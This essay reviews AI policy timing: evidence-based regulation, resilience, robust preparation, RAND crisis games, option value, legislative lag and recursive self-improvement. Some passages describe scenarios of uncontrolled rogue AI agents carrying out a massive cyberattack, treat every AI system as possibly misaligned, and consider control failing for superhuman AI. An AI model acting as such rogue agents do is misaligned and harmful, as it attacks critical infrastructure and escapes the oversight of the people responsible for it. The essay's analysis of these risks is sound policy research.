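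Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for more evidence are often used to delay action. They describe how industries used such demands to put off action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

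Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is biased. Companies decide what to publish about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For instance, a language model's subtle biases are harder to find than its openly prejudiced statements, and they often survive attempts to remove them. When disasters are rare, a good safety record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

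They also criticise the 2024 article for a conflict of interest. Five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that it didn't disclose, including a senior post at Meta and roles as co-founders of AI companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't say what they were. This is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that it's wrong.

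Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, while process regulation governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

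Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. They consider the burden small, since a badly drawn registration rule would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. Companies may worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if it persuaded policymakers that such rules were justified.

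Supporters of evidence-based policy have since moved closer to this view. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, say that policy must be informed by scientific evidence and also help generate it. They treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose motto is "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing an AI safety bill and calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists transparency, reporting of adverse events and adaptive regulatory thresholds among the California report's main recommendations. Most of these recommendations would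 fit on Casper and colleagues' list.

The two sides now largely agree that governments should require companies to provide more information. They still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model. The history of tobacco can't settle that, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real. A fairer sample would include the American restrictions on encryption software, which the government justified by saying that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled these back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Governments could guard against endless delay by stating in advance what evidence would be enough and setting a deadline for deciding even if that evidence hasn't arrived.

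### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, are more sceptical of restrictions. In a set of slides, Narayanan sums up their advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience is society's capacity to deal with harm, and governments have to build it before the harm occurs.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policymakers can't rely on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events or precise models to support them. It also says that experts are unlikely to agree and that a compromise between the two sides probably wouldn't work. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if many products then relied on the same model, attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them.

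Narayanan and Kapoor identify policies that should help whatever happens, including building technical expertise in government, setting up early warning systems and giving safety researchers legal protection. Other policies, such as encouraging companies to release open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing this second group cautiously while better preparing governments to change course.

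This part of their plan depends the most on adaptation. Its serious weakness is that a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if it stops encouraging open models. Step-by-step policy works best when the government can undo each step, so open releases need more evidence beforehand than, say, a temporary grant to help hospitals use AI for cyberdefence.

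In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan clarified that their argument about slow diffusion applies to jobs, not to misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. The danger from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. This fits Sarma and colleagues' rule that security policy shouldn't wait for economic effects, although Kapoor and Narayanan would respond to a dangerous capability mainly by strengthening defences.

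They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to come before anyone has demonstrated harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access can gain only a few months. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

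Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and these became standard tools for defenders. But they acknowledge that the early internet was painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites. AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. For biological weapons, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and better tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

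A delay of a few months could still help a hospital that already has security staff and the right tools, but it would do much less for one that still had to find the money. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends on governments investing before the dangerous capability appears, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American record is poor. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, while the president can restrict AI companies by acting alone. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures.

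## The case for preparing across scenarios now

A government can't wait for evidence if it has to build its defences before a danger appears. Sarma and colleagues base a third answer to the timing problem on this. They argue that a policy designed for the scaling maximalists' timelines may be premature if the paradigm shift advocates are right, while waiting for certainty may leave society unprepared if the maximalists are right. If AGI comes within a few years, a government may also have too little time to watch, learn and adjust. They conclude that the shortest timelines favour "robust preparation across scenarios rather than sequential adaptation", which means building now whatever would be useful in most futures.

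Unlike the asymmetry argument, this one doesn't require governments to plan around an early date. But its last step depends on early AGI being possible. If everyone knew that AGI would arrive after 2050, governments would have plenty of time to adapt and much less reason to build everything now.

### What RAND would build now

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments invest in the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends in AI capability, forums for international coordination, and staff with deep technical expertise. They expect these to stay useful because none depends on a particular technical design.

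Evaluating AI requires a steady supply of new tests. Leading tests often stop being useful within two years because the best models all get nearly perfect scores and some test questions leak into training data. The RAND review therefore recommends permanent funding for evaluators outside the AI companies to keep writing new tests and keep some of them secret. Tracking trends would mean following many signals at once, including the cost of training runs and the share of AI research that AI systems do. AI companies hold most of the data on that share, and each has reasons not to be the only one that publishes it.

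The review contrasts these investments with strategies that suit only one AGI timeline. For example, strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI arrives early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late.

A planner can check whether an investment is robust by testing it against each of the four expert positions. The entries in this table are inferences from how each measure works, not RAND's findings.

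| If this group is right | An evaluation laboratory | An international forum |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Could find a dangerous model before release, if it opens in time and can test the companies' internal models | Could give governments a way to talk in a crisis, but would probably be too slow to agree on rules |
| Paradigm shift advocates with nearer timelines | Keeps its staff but has to rewrite many tests when the new method arrives | Has a decade or so to agree on common tests |
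| More sceptical paradigm shift advocates | Tests narrower AI for dangers in cybersecurity and biology | May lose its members' interest unless it deals with AI already in use |
| Economic sceptics | Still needed for security, and could tell hospitals which systems are reliable | Could help countries coordinate taxes on AI companies |

The laboratory has useful work in all four cases, but it is most at risk in the maximalist case, where its value depends on how long the decision window lasts. The forum's value depends heavily on which countries belong to it. Sarma and colleagues suggest working through the OECD or the G7, but neither includes China, which may be the country the United States most needs to talk to if AGI is only a few years away.

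The review also claims that robust investments "dominate speculative bets". In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. The claim is too strong by that standard, because building capacity was the best policy in only two of the four scenarios in the invented regret table.

### Preparing in order to adapt faster

Sarma and colleagues seem to contradict themselves. They prefer preparation to sequential adaptation, yet they call flexibility and adaptiveness "particularly critical" and ask for triggers for reassessing policy. They also warn that static investments won't be enough if AI development speeds up. Some of the apparent contradiction may be loose wording, since they report that drafts written by language models sometimes used terms inconsistently.

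The two recommendations are compatible if the main purpose of preparing is to let a government adapt quickly. Trained evaluators help it recognise a danger sooner, and a law drafted in advance lets it respond faster. The review similarly defends spending on forecasts as a way to know what to watch and when to revisit a policy.

The doubling formula for triggers shows the benefit of a shorter lead time. Suppose again that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours. The table shows when a government has to start putting a safeguard in place if the lead time is two years and if it is six months.

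| Lead time | Start when AI can complete tasks of (length doubling every six months) | Start when AI can complete tasks of (length doubling every four months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 80 hours | About 57 hours |

With the shorter lead time, the government can see much more evidence before it commits, and it depends less on an accurate forecast. A two-month error in the doubling time changes the starting point by a factor of about 1.4 instead of four.

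On this reading, preparing and adapting differ mainly in how many measures a government gets ready before the evidence arrives. A government that adapts step by step gets the next measure ready, while one that prepares for the whole range of scenarios gets several ready and accepts that some will never be used. In the flood example, the council could have skipped the higher dike if early design and planning had cut the barrier's remaining building time from 25 years to 15.

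Some preparations help even if the government never adapts. A power station with a secure backup system may keep running through an attack that no one in government has noticed yet. Such protection is especially valuable on the shortest timelines, when even a fast response may come too late. RAND's advice makes most sense as a recommendation to do the slow parts of adapting in advance and to add protections that work without further decisions.

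### Rideout, option value and "anytime" safety

Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop on AI and national security with the think tank CIGI. The workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China. They want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons.

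During the Cold War, in the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack. By the late 1960s each had enough weapons that would survive a first strike, so leaders no longer had to respond immediately, and crises became less intense. On a podcast from RAND (2026), Frelinger concludes from this that "time is an asset". Mueller compares the approach of AGI to shooting the rapids, where a crew can't control the current or see far ahead and has to concentrate on keeping the boat upright.

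This is nearly the opposite of Plan A, which depends on governments controlling the pace of AI. The weak point in Frelinger's argument is the nuclear comparison. Submarines and hardened silos protected nuclear weapons from a first strike, but nobody has shown that an equally dependable defence against a far more capable AI exists. Frelinger also thinks the transition may last longer than some people imagine. That would give the United States time to build its defences, but a takeoff lasting only weeks would not.

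The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives similar advice on economic policy. Bo Li, its deputy managing director, said in April 2026 that governments shouldn't tie their policies to one view of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread, as News Ghana reported. He described one scenario with gradual, uneven adoption and another with a faster, wider rollout that could require large adjustments early on. The two scenarios could affect jobs, monetary policy and public budgets very differently.

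Li recommends policies with "high option value", which keep useful choices open. A benefit system built before it is needed would do this. Both of Li's scenarios concern how AI spreads, so they would be more useful to a finance ministry than to an agency worried about the theft of a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind applies the idea to its own safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it takes an "anytime" approach, concentrating on protections that the company could quickly add to the way it already develops models. This is good preparation for AGI arriving early, but it assumes that AGI will come from something like today's methods. If AGI needs a further invention, the protections might not fit the new system. By contrast, RAND's evaluation staff could learn to test a new kind of AI but might take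 years to recruit.

### What players found missing in crisis games

RAND has also used games to find out what governments would wish they had built before an AI crisis. In its Day After games, 10 to 16 players spend two hours responding to an invented crisis. According to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND starts with a crisis because the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. The government will more probably make policy in response to particular incidents, but it can still prepare for them.

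Rich Girven, who works on the games, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the programme's first year or so. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Each published report covers part of the programme. RAND based one on 26 games using five scenarios, including two about energy, and another on 17 games held or set in Europe. The reports probably share some games, so adding their totals would count those twice.

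Players in policy games about very different crises wanted the government to be able to judge AI systems for itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six games in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has AGI and asks for government help. Players had to judge whether these claims were believable before they could decide what to do.

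Players in Robot Insurgency faced a massive cyberattack that turned out to come from AI agents nobody controlled. Smith and colleagues report from four games that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Players also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure, a faster way to analyse AI systems and identify the attacker, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

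RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. The players included former officials, business leaders and AI policy experts from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would then fall just as demand for public spending rose. Governments could respond faster if they had already set up two measures the report recommends, up-to-date labour-market monitoring and emergency spending powers that they could activate once job losses crossed a threshold.

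Other needs were specific to one kind of crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The 119 participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a general AI laboratory wouldn't provide.

The games are useful evidence of what experienced people would find missing in a crisis, but they can't show how much a government should spend beforehand. In every scenario, AI gets ahead of governance, so players never have to defend a laboratory's budget in 2040 after 15 years without AGI. They can also request a new capability without giving up another to fund it. RAND chose the players for their experience, so they may favour the kinds of institutions they know. For the economic report, an AI tool combined the notes before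 the researchers reviewed the result.

Other AI games have similar limits. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. This supports RAND's case for international forums, but the conclusions depend on what the organisers noticed and how they designed the game.

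A better test would give half the groups, chosen at random, the laboratory and response plans that earlier players asked for. Researchers could then compare how the two halves handled the same crisis. The fishery experiment used similar random assignment to compare scenarios with forecasts.

### What two opposing camps agree on

Measures are more likely to be robust if people with opposing views of AI support them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out what people from two opposing camps agree on. Its contributors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect gradual change. The idea came from a workshop in July 2025, where some of them tried and failed to find strong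 disagreements about the next few years.

They agree that AI companies should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection. They want governments to have the technical expertise to follow AI development and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. The list covers three of RAND's four investments but doesn't mention international forums.

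The joint statement shows that two camps can agree on measures without agreeing on a forecast. This is useful because some of their shared predictions already look doubtful. In November 2025 they all thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures forecasters gave roughly even odds of full white-collar automation before 2028.

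The agreement comes from a few people who were willing to work together, and it doesn't include those who want faster AI development or who think AGI is mostly hype. Even the two camps that did agree remain far apart on the larger question. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

Their agreement does not extend to strong AGI. Both sides say that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor think other methods of control will help manage the effects of AI. The *AI 2027* group thinks those methods will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential.

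### Measures too weak for the worst case

If *AI 2027* is right about this, the measures that both camps accept could be far too weak. Each camp can veto anything it strongly dislikes, so the remaining measures will tend to be mild. For example, an audit might reveal that a superhuman AI was dangerous, but it wouldn't stop the AI.

One reply is that mild measures make stronger ones possible. For example, a government can't enforce a ban on dangerous models unless someone can test for the danger. But this helps only if the government later imposes the ban.

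A plan can be robust even if some of its measures help in only one scenario. Suppose general capacity helps whether AGI is early or late. An arrangement for shutting down data centres in an emergency would prevent a great deal of harm if AGI were early, but would cost a little to maintain if it were late.

| Plan | Loss if AGI is early | Loss if AGI is late |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 100 | 30 |
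| General capacity | 80 | 20 |
| General capacity and emergency shutdown | 30 | 22 |

A planner who accepts only measures that help in both scenarios would reject the shutdown arrangement and risk a loss of 80 points. Adding the arrangement increases the loss by 2 points if AGI is late and reduces it by 50 if AGI is early. The planner should therefore test the whole plan for robustness rather than each measure separately.

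Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans for near-term AGI. They point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, and that planning for a hard case often produces tools that also work in easier ones. That is probably true of a laboratory but less so of a shutdown arrangement, which might sit unused for decades.

### Whose goals a robust policy serves

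A planner has to decide what counts as a good result before calling a policy robust. Sarma and colleagues say they don't prescribe which values to put first. But they also say that for government, performing reasonably well across several futures means maintaining America's competitive advantage. Someone who thinks the race with China is itself the main danger would score the same policies very differently.

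According to Predd and colleagues, players in the Two Moonshots games who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

RAND's defenders could reply that evaluation and monitoring are useful for either goal. Both groups of players would want to know whether the American company really had AGI, and whether being first would give it a lasting advantage. But a government could use the answers to justify either racing ahead or making a deal, and building the laboratory lets it put off choosing between them.

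In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that the different sides could share. They propose that people should keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside AI, and that relations between rival powers should be stable enough to make this possible. Most people could accept both goals, but they are too general to help a president decide how much of America's lead to trade for how much stability.

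The problem is clearest with RAND's advice to keep supporting AI research and computing infrastructure whatever the timeline. This may help American competitiveness in all four scenarios, but if the goal is a slower race, it could do harm in several of them, most of all if AGI is close.

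## How long the decision window stays open

A government that builds a testing laboratory can put off choosing between racing China and making a deal with it, but only until AI forces the choice. The time available also decides whether adapting step by step is a sensible plan or a gamble. Adaptation works only if

*time to notice* + *time to decide* + *time to build* ≤ *warning time*.

Warning time runs from the first sign of a danger to the harm itself. Suppose a government needs six months to notice a danger, a year to pass a law and 18 months to build a safeguard. It would therefore need three years of warning, and if it got only two, the safeguard would be a year late.

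Recognising that AI progress has sped up can take months, even for people with the best data. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August 2026 the company reported that its models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on those it had observed. If the July models had in fact crossed the threshold, Anthropic took nearly four months to recognise the change, and a government would still have had to choose a response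 and build it.

### The value of deciding later

The case for waiting is that people usually know more later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) gave economists a way to value waiting for that knowledge. They considered a wilderness that developers could build on at any time but never restore.

In an invented example, a council can build a dam worth 50 in a wild valley. The valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds, and the council will find out which in ten years. Building now gives the council 50, and promising never to build also gives it 50 on average. By waiting, the council can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the dam otherwise, for an average of 75 (ignoring the cost of the delay). The extra 25 is the quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.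 According to the OECD, this reasoning requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to hold back AI until people understand it better. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when someone buys equipment that has only one use. Rules can also prevent research that a government can't later recover, so option value can justify delaying them. It therefore supports cheap preparations, such as hiring specialists who could later do other work, much more clearly than it supports strict rules.

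Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information would arrive whatever anyone decided, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. But what people learn about AI often depends on what they decide. A government with a testing laboratory learns more from two years of waiting than a government without one. Some information also comes only from use. Nobody can find out how well AI works in hospitals, for example, until some hospitals try it.

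Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, many sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns about its risks. The best path is for adoption to start slowly and then usually speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because the more damage the technology could do, the more important it is to learn about the risks first. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors might give the best results.

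The model suits decisions about using AI in courts or banks better than it suits the theft of a dangerous AI model, which could do harm before any firm had adopted it. The economist Joshua Gans is also more sceptical of acting in advance, and finds that rules applied after the event, especially legal liability, do better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. This is a good argument about harms that a company can pay for, but not about catastrophes, which no company could pay for.

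### A rule for acting or waiting

A government can combine these considerations in a simple rule. Suppose a preparation costs *k* and prevents a harm *H*, and the danger has a probability *p* of appearing. If the danger appears, a government that waits has a probability *q* of getting usable evidence in time.

Acting now costs *k* whatever happens. If the government waits, there are three possibilities:

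- The danger never appears, and waiting costs nothing.
- The danger appears and the evidence comes in time, so the government pays *k* after all. This has a chance of *pq*.
- The danger appears and the evidence comes too late, so the government suffers *H*. This has a chance of *p*(1 − *q*).

Acting now is cheaper on average when *k* < *pqk* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*, which rearranges to

*k*/*H* < *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

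The table shows the limit if the danger has a 20% chance of appearing.

| Chance that usable evidence comes in time | Act now if the preparation costs less than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% of the harm |
| 50% | 11% of the harm |
| 10% | 18% of the harm |

The rule also shows how likely timely evidence must be for waiting to be cheaper than preparing now. If a preparation costs 5% of the harm, the chance of evidence arriving in time must be above 79%. If it costs 1%, the chance must be above 96%. These thresholds fall quickly if the danger is less likely. With a 2% chance of danger, a preparation that costs 1% of the harm can wait if the chance of timely evidence is slightly above 50%.

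*q* depends on the policy measure as well as on AI. A rule that takes six months to introduce needs little warning, so its *q* might be 90%, while an institution that takes six years to build might have a *q* of 10%. A government could reasonably use the same forecast to decide to wait on the rule and start building the institution today.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- The preparation prevents the whole harm. If it prevents only half, the limits in the table fall by half.
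- The preparation costs the same early or late. A crash programme usually costs more, which favours acting now, but a later safeguard may fit the danger better, which favours waiting.
- There are no false alarms. If there are, a government that waits will sometimes pay for a safeguard it didn't need.
- The government cares only about the average result. One that particularly wants to avoid the worst outcome should act at a higher cost than the formula allows.
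- The chance of getting evidence in time doesn't depend on what the government does.

The last assumption is the most misleading, because a government can pay for better evidence. Suppose the harm is 100, preparation costs 5, the danger has a 20% chance of appearing, and evidence has a 50% chance of arriving in time to prepare. Waiting costs 10.5 on average, so the government should prepare now. If better monitoring raised the chance of timely evidence to 90%, waiting would cost only 2.9. The government should then be willing to pay up to 2.1 for the monitoring and delay the rest of the preparation.

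### How timing changes the stress test

The invented stress test assumed that building capacity would help even if AGI arrived by 2030, with a loss of 45 rather than the 100 from waiting. The loss from building capacity might be 80 if the laboratory opened too late. If clear evidence came early enough, a government that had waited could still respond, which might cut its loss from 100 to 40.

The table shows which policy has the lowest expected loss in each case, depending on the chance of AGI by 2030. As before, the only alternative is AGI after 2050.

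| Assumption | Waiting is best | Building capacity is best | Strict rules are best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | Below 11% | 11% to 65% | Above 65% |
| Capacity comes too late (45 becomes 80) | Below 26% | 26% to 36% | Above 36% |
| Evidence comes in time for those who wait (100 becomes 40) | Below 78% | Never | Above 78% |
| Same evidence also helps capacity (45 becomes 35) | Below 58% | 58% to 85% | Above 85% |

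If capacity comes too late, it almost stops working as a compromise. Under the original losses, an official who puts the chance of early AGI at 20% and one who puts it at 60% could both support capacity. Now the first should prefer waiting and the second should prefer strict rules. Capacity also loses its advantage on minimax regret, because its largest regret rises from 15 to 50, compared with 35 for strict rules.

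If evidence comes in time, waiting has the lowest expected loss over most of the range. The comparison slightly understates the value of capacity, because a government with a laboratory would see the same evidence and could probably use it better. The last row allows for this, and waiting still does best up to a 58% chance of early AGI. Minimax regret still favours capacity in both cases, because waiting continues to do badly in the two scenarios the table leaves out.

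People who agree on the chance of early AGI can still disagree about what to do if they expect different lead times. Lead times are easier to investigate than AGI timelines, because a government can look up how long it took to staff its last new agency.

### AI's pace and the law's

METR measures AI progress partly by task horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* puts the most recent doubling at four months.

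| Time for the task horizon to double | Doublings in two years | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 | About 13 times |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 300 times |

If a legislature took two years to pass a law, the law would apply to models with a task horizon 13 to 300 times as long as today's. The danger wouldn't necessarily grow by the same factor. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that fails half the time may be useless to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Someone making a biological weapon would still need a laboratory and materials. A model could also become more dangerous in ways the horizon doesn't measure, such as by getting better at persuasion.

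Actual laws have often taken longer than two years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026, as the National Law Review reported, a new law moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. The shorter delay is 16 months, enough for four doublings at the four-month rate. Employers will have to meet some of these duties more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

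New York has moved faster with a narrower law. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports from the largest AI developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. It mostly requires companies to provide information, whereas the EU's high-risk rules also need technical standards and people to assess compliance.

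Both laws start on a fixed date, whatever AI can do by then. That gives companies certainty, but if a danger arrives early, the law won't yet be in force. A legislature could add a condition that brings the date forward if AI passes an agreed threshold. The EU's experience shows that legislators can also postpone a date.

Legislation is usually the slowest part of a response. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before anyone has settled the main disputes about AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore, a co-author of the RAND review, now says it is time to prepare.

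### Whether progress will speed up

Even a fast doubling time is a steady rate. The decision window would close sooner if AI sped up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. People disagree about whether this process could keep accelerating on its own.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when an acceleration in AI progress could become self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their model follows a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make AI better.

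They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that a 15% rise in research productivity would make algorithms about 15% more efficient, and that each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. So if one extra point raised research productivity by 15%, it would lead to roughly one more point (15 × 0.065). If it raised productivity by more than that, each gain would be larger than the last, and if by less, the gains would shrink.

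Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the real figure. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of that period had found no clear benefit to programmers, but Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the effect of each point has been growing. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

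Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Different productivity figures could explain much of the gap. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, those gains would give about 2 to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be roughly three and a half to seven times stronger. People have badly misjudged their own speed with AI tools before, so better measurements of productivity would do more to settle this dispute than better theory.

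METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) changed the argument because it measured progress inside a company. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to the tests.

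METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't achieved this by adding computing power more quickly. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

The speed-up surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't show that self-improvement can sustain itself, since Anthropic was adding staff and computing power throughout.

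Visible speed is a poor guide to the loop's strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows an idea from epidemics, which grow only if each case causes more than one new case. In its model, an improvement in AI must similarly lead to more than one equal improvement in the next generation. AI development could pass that point before any acceleration is visible, and it could also move very fast without passing it.

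The loop could still weaken, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and the easy improvements may run out. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may need ever more automation just to maintain their current pace. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues the opposite. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence in working through many small improvements. In mathematics, AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

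The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at the well-defined tasks that tests measure without improving as much at harder-to-define skills such as research taste. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research needn't lead quickly to general superintelligence. Narrow acceleration would leave more time to prepare for job losses but not necessarily for cyberattacks, because writing code is one of the easiest tasks for AI companies to test.

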